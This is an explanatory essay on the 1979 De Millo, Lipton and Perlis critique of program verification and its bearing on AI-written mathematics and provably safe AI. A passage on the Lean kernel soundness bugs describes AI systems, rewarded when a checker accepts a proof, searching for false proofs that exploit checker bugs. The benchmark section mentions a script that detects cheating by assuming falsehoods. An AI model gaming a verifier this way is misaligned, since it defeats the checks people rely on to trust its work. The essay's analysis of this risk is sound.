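# De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's 1979 critique of program verification and its bearing on provably safe AI

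## What program verification is, and how the 1979 paper came to attack it

Program verification uses formal logic to prove that a program meets its specification, a precise written statement of what the program must do or must never do. Testing compares a program's results with the expected ones for some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input the specification allows, including those nobody thought to try. In May 1979, the American computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification was bound to fail. Their argument now also applies to proposals by some AI researchers to build AI systems with proofs of safety.

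Verification had a practical appeal in the 1960s and 1970s. Tony Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, estimated that testing often took more than half the time of a programming project. He also wrote that a missed error might cause a lost spacecraft, a collapsed building, a crashed aeroplane or a world war.

### Proving a division program correct

Hoare's own example was the division of whole numbers by repeated subtraction. Given x and y, the program finds the quotient q and the remainder r:

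```
r := x
q := 0
while r ≥ y do
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

The sign := means "takes the value". With x = 17 and y = 5, r runs through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q runs through 0, 1, 2 and 3. The loop then stops because 2 is less than 5, and the result is correct, since 17 = 3·5 + 2.

The specification consists of a precondition, x ≥ 0 and y > 0, which must be true before the program starts, and a postcondition, x = q·y + r with 0 ≤ r < y, which must be true when it finishes. No number of trial runs can establish the postcondition for every x and y. The proof does this using an invariant, a statement that is true each time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is x = q·y + r, with r ≥ 0.

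1. *It holds at the start.* There q = 0 and r = x, so q·y + r = x, and r ≥ 0 because x ≥ 0.
2. *Each pass preserves it.* A pass replaces r by r − y and q by q + 1. The new sum is (q + 1)·y + (r − y), which is q·y + r again, which is x. The new remainder is not negative, because the program enters the loop only when r ≥ y.
3. *It gives the right answer at the end.* The loop stops only when r < y. Put that together with the invariant and the result is the postcondition.
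4. *The loop does end.* Each pass lowers r by y, which is at least 1, and r can never fall below 0. So there can be at most x passes.

Hoare left out the fourth step, which is separate from the others. He allowed x and y to be any nonnegative integers, so y could be 0, in which case the loop subtracts zero forever. His theorem is still true, because P{Q}R means that if P holds before program Q runs, R will hold when Q completes. A program that never completes cannot violate this condition. Computer scientists now call this partial correctness. If the proof also covers termination, they call it total correctness. Jean-Christophe Filliâtre's *Euclidean division* rewrites the example for Why3, a modern verification tool. The programmer writes the precondition, the postcondition, the invariant and the shrinking quantity r into the program, and the tool works out which facts remain to be proved.

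### Floyd's and Hoare's rules

The four steps above are an ordinary mathematical argument. A formal proof is written out so fully that a machine can check every step against fixed rules. Hoare supplied such rules for a small programming language. The central rule is for assignment, and it works backwards. For something to be true of x after x := f, it must be true of f before. For x = q·y + r to hold after the last line of the loop, x = (q + 1)·y + r must hold just before that line. For that to hold after r := r − y, x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y) must hold before it, and this simplifies to the invariant, x = q·y + r. A second rule joins consecutive statements. A third says that if the body of a loop preserves an invariant, then when the loop ends, the invariant is still true and the loop's condition is false.

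The division program has only four assignments and a loop, but Hoare's formal proof of it takes twelve lines and uses nine axioms of arithmetic. He wrote that, like all formal proofs, it was "excessively tedious", and he expected more powerful general rules to shorten such work.

Alan Turing and John von Neumann had each proved a small program correct in this way long before, but neither proof was published until well after its author's death, according to *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a 1989 draft by John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence. Robert Floyd gave the method its general form in *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967). He attached a statement to each arrow of a flowchart and required a proof, for every box, that if the statement on the way in is true, then so is the statement on the way out. It follows, by induction on the number of boxes executed, that if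 the statement is true when the program is entered, the statement where it exits is also true. To prove termination, he attached to each arrow a quantity that every step must lower and that cannot decrease forever. His examples also included division, as Filliâtre shows in *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*.

Floyd also saw that a machine could do much of this work. The programmer would write statements at the entrances and at one point in each innermost loop, and a verifying program would fill in the other statements and try to complete the proof.

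### What the proof leaves out

The division proof is about the whole numbers of mathematics, which have no largest member, but a computer's integers have a maximum. Hoare illustrated the problem with an imaginary machine whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3. On such a machine, 2 + 2 might halt the program, give 3 (the largest value available), or wrap round to 0, depending on the design. He picked axioms that hold under all three treatments and suggested adding another to describe the machine at hand. The division program happens to be safe, since q and r never exceed x and therefore fit in the machine if x does. But this needs a separate argument, and a program that adds up a long column of figures can still exceed the maximum. The proof also doesn't cover speed, and this program takes a billion passes to divide a billion by 1.

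A program can also meet its specification without doing what its users want. Suppose someone wants to know how many five-seat cars will carry 17 people. The program returns 3, exactly as specified, but three cars seat only 15. W. D. Maurer, a verification researcher at George Washington University, drew this distinction in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). A proof can establish what he called program correctness, meaning that the program satisfies its specification, but not specification correctness, meaning that the specification is what the users wanted.

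McCarthy gives a longer list of what can still go wrong with a verified program. The machine may break down, or the manual may describe it wrongly. The compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, may be faulty, and so may the software that checked the proof.

### Who checks the checker

That last possibility seems to open an endless regress, in which each verifier needs another to verify it. McCarthy answered that a verifier is a single program, so it deserves a great deal of human scrutiny if many people will rely on it. He added that a verifier can check proofs about itself, though he granted that this settles nothing in principle.

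Proof assistants build the first answer into their design. A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs; the best-known today are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). The user states a theorem and supplies the main steps, and search procedures try to fill in the small ones. A small component called the trusted checker then examines every step and accepts it only if the fixed rules of the logic permit it. Robin Milner's group at Edinburgh built a system along these lines, called LCF, in the 1970s. With this design, most of the software does not have to be correct. A bug in a search procedure may waste the user's time, but it cannot get a false theorem past a sound checker. A bug in the checker itself could let a false theorem through, so designers keep the checker small. The checker does not test whether the theorem, as stated, means what its readers think it means.

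### Verification in the 1970s

Such tools were few and new when De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote. James King had described a program verifier in his 1969 doctoral thesis at Carnegie-Mellon, and Donald Good's 1970 thesis at Wisconsin described a system that would divide the work between person and machine. Robert Boyer and J Moore had a theorem prover suited to Lisp programs. Euclid's designers expected every program written in that language to be verified. Much of the best-known work was still done by hand. In 1971 Hoare published a proof of FIND, a short procedure that finds the item that would be in a given position if a list were sorted. He constructed the proof alongside the code.

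FIND is a few lines long and useful almost anywhere. Nobody had verified a payroll system. De Millo and colleagues complained that, "at this late date", there was not even one verification of a working system. This may have been slightly too strong, since Maurer's letter cited his own 1976 proof for a flight-director program on an airborne minicomputer, though he did not claim that such work was cheap. Floyd's method had originally covered only the simplest kinds of statement, and extending it to a business language like Cobol had taken years. Maurer offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000 and conceded that the price made no commercial sense. Ralph London, another supporter of verification, doubted that anyone could build a reliable verifier that would run unattended.

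Academics urged verification methods on working programmers, who mostly ignored them, according to Robert Glass's later column *The Proof of Correctness Wars*. So the 1979 attack was a dispute among academics.

### The authors and their paper

Alan Perlis, of Yale, was the senior figure, with tenure and a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Floyd had credited his own methods of proof to ideas of Perlis and Saul Gorn, so Perlis was attacking a field he had helped to start. Richard De Millo, at Georgia Tech, and Richard Lipton, at Yale, did not yet have tenure. Bill Gasarch (2021), in *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper*, thought it took courage for them to publish.

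In *Discussion About Proving—Again*, Lipton (2022) recalls that he and De Millo took three approaches to program correctness in the late 1970s. One was the 1979 critique, and another was random testing, a rival to verification. If a program is supposed to compute a polynomial of limited degree, a wrong polynomial can agree with the right one at only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so a few tests at random points leave a tiny and calculable chance of missing the error.

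The remaining one, mutation testing, measures how good a set of tests is. The tester makes many small changes to a program and checks whether the tests detect them. If r ≥ y becomes r > y in the division program, for instance, the test 17 ÷ 5 still gives 3 remainder 2, but 15 ÷ 5 exposes the change by giving 2 remainder 5. A tester who had tried only the first would learn that more tests were needed. Lipton calls the method powerful but says it cannot provide mathematical certainty. All this work gave him and De Millo a stake in the dispute, but also more experience of checking programs than the word "critics" suggests.

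The idea for the paper grew out of discussions at a US Department of Defense conference on software in Durham, North Carolina, in July 1976. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis presented a first version of *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* at the Symposium on Principles of Programming Languages in Los Angeles in January 1977. That April they submitted it to *Communications of the ACM*, the main journal of the Association for Computing Machinery. The printed article gives only "Received October 1978", and the editors later apologised for omitting the earlier date. Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of mathematical methods in programming, attacked the conference version in April 1978 under the title "A Political Pamphlet from the Middle Ages".

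Both the 1977 and 1979 versions say that verification is bound to fail at its main purpose, but the 1977 text ends with some hope. It says there is "every reason to believe" that social mechanisms could make verification more like real mathematics, for instance through libraries of general program structures and through proofs written at a higher level than the code. The 1979 text still recommends reusable structures, but as a way to make software reliable and no longer as a way to improve verification. It adds a long argument that large programs are not just small ones scaled up. The "death knell" for verification, which Glass quotes as if from 1977, comes from the 1979 text.

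In November 1979 the journal printed ten pages of letters about the paper, most of them delighted and a few hostile, with a reply from the authors. *The Mathematical Intelligencer*, a magazine for mathematicians, reprinted the paper in 1980. Decades later, Harry Lewis of Harvard included it among the 46 classic papers in his anthology *Ideas That Created the Future*. Lipton reports in *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) that a colleague of Lewis's had objected because he thought it too polemical. At a public discussion of the paper with De Millo and Lipton in 2021, Gasarch noted the view that it had cut funding for verification and steered students away from the field. He gives no figures, and the speakers were not neutral.

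De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argue that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, retell it, generalise it and use it, not because anyone has written the proof out in formal logic. They say program verifications are so long and dull that nobody will ever do these things with them. They conclude that verification cannot give people more confidence in software, and that computer scientists should stop trying to prove programs perfect and aim to make them reliable, as engineers do with bridges.

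## Does a proof need human readers to be believed?

The case against program proofs in the 1979 paper rests on four premises:

1. People come to trust a theorem because a community reads its proof, retells it, generalises it and uses the result.
2. A community does this only with proofs that people want to read.
3. Proofs of programs are long, shallow and dull, so nobody will read them.
4. Nothing else can take the readers' place.

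If all four are true, a verification cannot raise anyone's confidence in a program, however sound its logic.

### The evidence from mathematics

De Millo and colleagues describe a proof as a message. A mathematician explains it to a colleague at a blackboard, circulates a draft, then sends it to referees, and at any stage people may lose interest or find a mistake. Those who believe the proof restate it in their own terms. Gauss found at least half a dozen proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a law about the remainders of square numbers, and by 1979 there were more than fifty. When Paul Cohen used a technique called forcing in set theory in 1964, hardly anyone understood it. Other mathematicians then translated it into algebra and found the generalisations useful, and it became routine material for graduate students.

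De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also give examples of failed proofs. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. It stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. More recently, an American and a Japanese group of topologists had announced contradictory results about the same homotopy group, an algebraic object that describes the ways a sphere can map into a space. The groups exchanged proofs, and although each was eager to find an error in the other's, neither could. A third group then produced another proof, which agreed with the Americans, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider its work. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis concluded that a proof by itself does little to raise confidence, and that other mathematicians, not formal logic, correct mathematicians' errors.

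These stories show that publishing a proof doesn't settle whether it is correct, but they are weak evidence that readers reliably catch mistakes. Kempe's readers took eleven years to find his, and the topologists never found theirs. They accepted the result that had two proofs over the one that had a single proof. The paper also cites the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that his colleagues publish 200,000 theorems a year, and it says they ignore most of them. So most published theorems never get the scrutiny that is supposed to make them believable.

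The authors also accused verifiers of drawing the wrong analogy between mathematics and programming, and offered their own:

| Mathematics | Programming, as verifiers supposedly saw it | Programming, as the three authors saw it |
|---|---|---|
| theorem | program | specification |
| proof | verification | program |
| imaginary formal proof | no counterpart | verification |

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis compare a program to an ordinary proof, which people can read, use and improve. They compare a verification to the complete formal derivation that mathematicians suppose to exist behind a proof but almost never write down. They argue that if mathematics can manage without these derivations, programming should be able to manage without verification.

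### Are program proofs unreadable?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis imagine a programmer who submits a 300-line program and gets back a 20,000-line verification, about 67 lines of proof for each line of code. The 1977 version had a similar ratio, 66 to 1, which Dijkstra called a caricature in *A Political Pamphlet from the Middle Ages* (1978). He also thought their reasoning was circular, because they supported the claim that nobody communicated these proofs only by describing them as too long, ugly and boring to communicate. Dijkstra said, without giving an example, that researchers were busy exchanging ideas about how to make such proofs elegant, and that a mathematician's job was to arrange an argument so that needless formal steps disappeared.

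De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote that anyone who ran into the hall to announce a verification would become a social pariah. Maurer replied that he had once driven back to a colleague's office to do almost exactly that. The colleague couldn't work out why an 11-line program for sorting 100 numbers always finished. The program compares the numbers in positions I and I + 1. If they are in order, it moves forward one place. If not, it swaps them and moves back one place, except at the start of the list, where it moves forward. It stops when I reaches 100. Because I can go down as well as up, its value alone isn't enough to show that the program ends.

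The proof needed a shrinking quantity, like r in the division program. Counting the neighbouring pairs that are out of order doesn't work: the list 2, 3, 1 has one such pair, and swapping the 3 and the 1 gives 2, 1, 3, which also has one. Maurer was about a mile down the interstate when he thought of counting all the pairs that are out of order, neighbours or not. Call this number U. Each swap lowers U by exactly 1. Maurer's measure was 2U − I + 99, and it falls in all three cases:

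- *No swap, move forward.* U stays the same and I rises by 1, so the measure falls by 1.
- *Swap, move back.* U falls by 1, which takes 2 off the measure, and the lower I puts 1 back. The measure again falls by 1.
- *Swap at the start, move forward.* U falls by 1 and I rises by 1, so the measure falls by 3.

The measure can't be negative, because U is at least 0 and I is at most 99 whenever the program makes a comparison. For the list 2, 3, 1, with 2 in place of 99, its values are 5, 4, 3 and 0. For 100 numbers it starts at 9,998 or less, so the program makes fewer than 10,000 comparisons.

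De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied that Maurer had been able to mull over his program because it was compact, clean and interesting. They asked whether he would have driven back for a report writer buried in a Cobol accounting package. They also said that he and Leslie Lamport, another critic, could not tell algorithms from programs. This was unfair to Lamport, whose letter had a footnote on that distinction. But the point about accounting packages is a good one, and Maurer half conceded it. He said that people share the informal stage of a verification, when they look for the right invariant or measure, but that nobody can really read the formal version. He added that the same is true of any completely formal proof in mathematics. So De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were wrong about algorithms and probably right about most commercial code, and the dispute is about whether a proof is worth having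 if nobody reads it.

### Trusting a machine instead of readers

Maurer compared verifiers to compilers. People once translated programs into machine instructions by hand, and many disliked the first compilers, which mechanized a fascinating human job and produced code that was much too long. Programmers now trust compilers without reading the code they produce, and Maurer hoped they would come to trust verifiers too.

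One weakness in comparing verifiers to compilers is that a compiler's errors are easier to notice. A bad translation often causes a visible failure when the program runs, and millions of users test the compiler without meaning to. If a verifier wrongly approves a program, the mistake may go unnoticed until the program fails, perhaps years later. Trust in a verifier therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as close human scrutiny of a small checker or a second checker written by someone else.

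De Millo, Lipton and Perlis gave another reason to rule out machines, citing results that a computer able to decide every statement up to a modest length, even in some simple theories, would have to fill the universe. Maurer answered that this was no reason to give up on the statements people care about. In his experience, formalising an ordinary proof makes it ten to a hundred times longer, provided one may use already known theorems.

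Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, turned De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's analogy against them. If "specification" becomes "type" in the right-hand column of the table, the result is close to the Curry–Howard correspondence, which logicians already knew before 1979. A type describes what kind of value a program produces, such as a whole number or a list, and compilers check types routinely. In a rich enough type system, a type can express a whole specification. For division, the type could be "for every x and every y > 0, a pair q and r such that x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y". A program of this type has to supply the two numbers together with a proof that they meet these conditions. Checking the proof is the same operation as checking the type, so verification no longer corresponds to something imaginary in the analogy.

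Type checking also doesn't require anyone to expand a proof down to first principles, because the checker verifies a lemma once and later proofs can use it. This is how people had already formalised the prime number theorem and the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had failed to prove, in tens of thousands of lines each. But the correspondence doesn't make formal proofs attractive, and Asperti and colleagues themselves found a finished one "somberly boring".

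### How reliable are human readers?

Lamport wrote that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that he did not want a general election to decide which. This objection is partly misdirected, since De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were writing about how people come to believe theorems, not about what makes them true. But a description of mathematicians' habits isn't enough to support their conclusion, which also requires the community's judgement to be the only good reason for belief, and that judgement has sometimes failed.

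In a 2014 essay on why he turned to proof assistants, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky described a mistake in a key lemma of a paper he had written in the early 1990s. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work, but none of them noticed the mistake. Voevodsky found it himself in 1999–2000, while giving lectures at which a colleague checked every step. The lemma could not be repaired as stated, though a weaker one turned out to be enough. The error had gone unnoticed for years even though mathematicians had read, retold and used the paper, which is the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis rely on to establish confidence in a proof.

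Thomas Hales proved Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to pack equal spheres, using extensive computation. Asperti and colleagues report that after three years, the referees for *Annals of Mathematics* believed the proof was correct but said they could not check it thoroughly. The journal published a short version and put the code online without reviewing it. Hales then started a project to check the whole proof formally, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014.

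Less famous papers have problems too. Manuel Eberl wrote on the mailing list of the proof assistant Isabelle that it is at most a slight exaggeration to say that formalising any non-trivial published proof will probably turn up mistakes, gaps or missing cases. One case he cited had no easy repair, and the solution was to prove a stronger statement with a much more complicated proof. Readers are still useful, but a machine can check details more reliably.

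### AI-written mathematics in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. No community could read that much in a week. Around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the release on Lance Fortnow's website, notes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues".

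Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code, Xena reports. This is weak evidence for machine checking, because all three withdrawals came from one mistake, and more than half of all the released papers had no Lean code, so a single mistake would probably have fallen among them anyway. A better reason to trust the checked papers is that a checker examines every step and catches errors such as a wrong sign, which a tired referee can miss.

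Formalising a proof used to take years, as it did for Hales, but this is changing. In June 2026 Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, announced that he had guided ChatGPT to produce a complete Lean version of a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős, with no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis assumed in 1979 that formal detail was too much work to write out, which is no longer true, at least for mathematics.

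### What people still have to read

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the claim in the paper, so somebody still has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. This can be hard because familiar notation may change meaning without warning. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may no longer mean the same thing. The reader must also look for unproved assumptions, which Lean can list.

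Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later there was some evidence that they don't always match. According to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem in about 38 of 290 cases. One of the papers claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code proved more than this, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

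This is the mathematical version of Maurer's distinction between program correctness and specification correctness. There is far less to read, perhaps a page of definitions instead of a hundred pages of argument, but a person still has to do some of that reading.

People also have to examine the checker. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the claim that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers n by 3n + 1. Lean accepted it and listed no unproved assumptions. The proof exploited a bug in Lean's trusted checker that let users prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the same bug to prove that 0 = 1. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report, according to their own account, excerpted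 in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

An independent checker called Nanoda had also accepted the false proof, and Brossard took this to show that rechecking was not enough. According to Lean's release notes for 28 July 2026, Nanoda's bug was different from Lean's, and Kumar's proof exploited both. A second checker is still worth having, because anyone forging a proof must find a bug in each.

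Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, once told its users that he had never seen a bug that let the checker accept a false proof spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, wrong axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. He was talking about people who wanted their proofs to be right. An honest user is unlikely to stumble on a false proof that fits a bug, but an AI system that is rewarded whenever a checker accepts a proof may search for one. Patrick Hulin found another bug in Lean's checker with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to Lean's notes for 22 July. In a comment that Brossard quotes, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says he expects more of this because AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs". This matters for AI safety proposals that depend on proofs being easy to check.

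### Proofs that nobody understands

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis liked the mathematician Yuri Manin's remark that a good proof makes us wiser. A machine check doesn't do that. Asperti and colleagues, following the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, distinguish two jobs that proofs have done since Euclid, certifying that a statement is true and explaining why. A computer can certify the statement, and people can look for the explanation. At least one company, Axiom, already works this way. Its system writes a proof in Lean, and human mathematicians then write an accompanying academic explanation, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

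Checked proofs can even help people collaborate. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought no community could form around verifications, because nobody would have a reason to use anyone else's. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), de Moura says mathematicians' favorite thing about Lean is that they can work with people they have never met. One person sets out the structure of a project, and strangers around the world fill in the missing proofs. They can use each other's lemmas without reading the proofs, because Lean has checked them.

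But an explanation written afterwards may not replace what people learn by looking for the proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Henry Yuen writes that he spent years as a student on a problem in quantum information theory. He proved a partial result in 2016, and AI has now settled the question he left open. He says the struggle taught him a lot of mathematics and showed him that he could solve hard problems. The day after OpenAI's October release, an association of professional mathematicians complained more broadly that mathematicians had not asked for this work, and called for a science centred on human understanding, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

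The loss is smaller for programs. Engineers who maintain a system need to understand it, but almost everyone who wants a proof about a payroll program wants it to ensure that people are paid correctly, not to learn from it. In their reply to Maurer, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote that computer scientists enjoy programming but that "to the rest of the world the computer is a tool". They meant this as a reason why nobody would read verifications, but it is also a reason to think that a dull proof checked only by a machine might be good enough.

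## Can real systems be specified and verified?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also had objections that would matter even if nobody had to read a proof. They pointed out that somebody has to turn people's informal requirements into a formal program, and that no proof can cover that step. They thought this was self-evident and were surprised that verifiers disputed it.

Maurer accepted the point. He wrote that most verifiers, himself included, had long ignored it, but that their old view had been obsolete for at least two years. They could prove programs correct, but had "no way of proving what users want". He expected verified programs to fail as a workforce does when it works to rule, by obeying every instruction slavishly. For example, a program might send out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had specified otherwise.

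Richard Hill, who had spent ten years on statistical software, thought specification errors were the more urgent problem. His letter cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, whose staff spent 48% of their hours on maintenance and enhancement. Emergency fixes and routine debugging took only 17% of that time, or about 8% of all hours, while enhancements for users took 40%, or about 19%. So perfect program correctness would have saved these organisations little time once a program was in use.

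Another correspondent, Joshua Turner, argued that a machine-readable specification is itself a program, about as long as the original and as likely to contain mistakes. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis asked why anyone would then bother to write the program as well. For many programs, a good answer is that a specification describes the result without describing how to find it. The condition x = q·y + r with 0 ≤ r < y fits on one line and stays the same whether the program subtracts repeatedly or uses a much faster method. This answer is weaker for a payroll. The French National Railroad had more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill and one for downhill, and both the specification and the program would have to list them all.

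De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also argued that checking a program against its specification is worthwhile only if people derived the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, its designers change either the program or the specification to fit the other. This weakens the check, but a proof can still help. If a designer quietly changes the car-sharing program's specification to "round down", the change is at least in a short document where a user can object to it.

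### Large systems and constant change

Verifiers hoped to move from small algorithms to big systems by verifying the parts and combining the proofs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis said this would fail because real systems aren't made of tidy algorithms. They cited an estimate that more than half the code in a production system consists of user interfaces and error messages. The specifications are often about as long as the systems and change daily or hourly. Changing one line, or even one bit, can break a program, so they saw no reason to believe that a proof would still hold after a one-line change.

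Maurer called this one of the paper's most important fallacies. A careless edit can break a correct program, but it doesn't follow that a careful edit invalidates its proof. Suppose a billing system calls the division program in fifty places. The proof of each caller uses only the precondition and postcondition of division, not its code. If someone replaces repeated subtraction with a faster method, only the division proof has to change. In general, a main program with n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, and an edit inside one subroutine affects one of them. If someone changes the postcondition, though, all fifty callers may need new proofs.

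The best evidence on this comes from seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to the processor and memory. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) gives its size in 2009 as 8,700 lines of C, with 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof that took 20 person-years. There were 23 lines of proof for each line of code, about a third of the ratio that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis imagined. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2009) gives the length of the top-level specification as 4,900 lines, more than half that of the C code. So the 1979 claim about the size of specifications was roughly right in this case, but the specification's length didn't prevent the verification.

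Klein and colleagues also reported what it cost to change the kernel:

- *A new system call that combined a few existing ones* took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to verify.
- *A large set of new features*, including interrupts and address spaces, changed 12% of the existing code in the kernel's prototype and added another 37%. Verifying the result took 32% of the effort already spent on proof.
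- *A new way for programs to reply to messages* made up less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions used throughout the proof. It cost 17% of the original proof effort.

Maurer was right that most of a proof survives a local edit. But the work needed to repair the rest depends on how many other proofs relied on what changed, so a small edit can require a lot of it, as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis feared.

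Designers can also use verification while a specification is still changing. Signal, the encrypted messaging service, recently added a protocol called SPQR to protect conversations against future quantum computers. The verification company Cryspen helped Signal's engineers write formal models of the protocol. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* reports that the engineers maintained the models themselves through a series of revisions. The automatic tool ProVerif rechecks the models as part of the routine tests on the code. Cryspen was describing its own work, and the models cover the protocol's design, not every line of the program. Still, ordinary engineers kept a formal description up to date while the design changed, which De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought only a fanatic would attempt.

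### Bugs in verified software

In their reply to the letters, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote that there was "absolutely no objective evidence" that verification worked as well as even ad hoc testing. The proof of seL4's C code now provides some evidence. Before the proof began, the team had tested the kernel and students had used it in projects, which turned up 16 defects. The proof uncovered another 144 that the earlier testing and use had missed. This isn't a fair comparison, since 20 person-years of extra testing would have found more bugs too.

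Xavier Leroy and his colleagues used Rocq to prove that CompCert, a C compiler, produces machine code that behaves as the source program should. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and looked for cases where the results disagreed. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. In CompCert, they found some wrong translations that came from the front end, which nobody had verified yet, but none from the verified middle part, where every other compiler they tested had bugs. After the developers fixed the errors, Yang and colleagues found no more wrong translations in about six years of processor time.

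One CompCert bug came from an error in the proof's assumptions. The formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted the size limit on numbers in certain instructions. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction containing −44,432, even though the instruction's 16-bit field can't hold a number below −32,768. The proof didn't rule this out because it relied on the faulty description. But the assembler, a separate program that turns the compiler's output into binary code, rejected the instruction.

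*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, each of which runs on several computers that cooperate over a network. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the protocols that coordinate the computers, although protocol bugs are common in unverified systems. They then built a tool to test the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

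### Do proofs make designers careless?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis feared that people who believed a program was provably right would remove its safeguards, so that when it did fail, the failure would be massive. They called this the Titanic effect. Their example was the programming language Euclid, whose designers had made no special provision for handling errors while a program was running, because they expected every program to be verified. The three authors added that a programmer who sees the message "VERIFIED" doesn't know the limits within which the program will work, or what it will do beyond them.

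Maurer replied that the limits are in the precondition, and that a program can test its own input before it starts. For example, the division program could check that y isn't 0. He also wanted the verifier to print its assumptions and conclusions instead of just "VERIFIED". This is good advice, but it only covers assumptions that somebody thought to write down. Nobody had written down the PowerPC limit, and CompCert's users were protected because the assembler made its own check. So the warning about removing redundancy was sound, though neither bug study measured whether designers of verified systems do remove it.

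De Millo, Lipton and Perlis advised programmers to imitate engineers. Maurer answered that engineers also use proofs, which are approximate but still raise confidence. He blamed the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940 on designers who hadn't tried to prove it would stand. The three authors called this a complete distortion, and they were right about the history. The bridge's designer had calculated the effect of steady wind pressure, but not of the oscillations that destroyed the bridge. His mistake was much like the one in CompCert's description of the processor.

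Lamport later complained, in a note on his *Letter to the Editor*, that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had contrasted a reasonable engineering approach that used no verification with an unrealistic view of verification. He admitted that quite a few naive people held that view. Engineers can prove the core of a system correct and still test the parts that the proof assumes are correct.

### Automatic verification

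De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote that fully automatic verifiers were "out of the question". Maurer agreed, except for the simplest programs, but thought a verifier could still be useful if the programmer supplied enough guidance. He said that for machine-language programs this guidance was normally at least as long as the program.

By 2025, language models could supply much of it. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested nine models on more than 2,000 tasks in each of three languages. Vericoding is their word for having an AI write both a program and a proof that the program meets a given specification. One task is to write a function that adds two binary numbers, each given as a list of digits. The specification defines the number that a list represents, and requires the result to be a valid list of binary digits whose number is the sum of the other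 two.

The model sent its answer to a checker and received any error messages, usually with five attempts in all. A script looked for cheating, such as an instruction to assume something false. The headline figures count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it:

| Language | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% |
| Verus, a verification system for Rust | 44% | 30.9% |
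| Lean | 27% | 17.9% |

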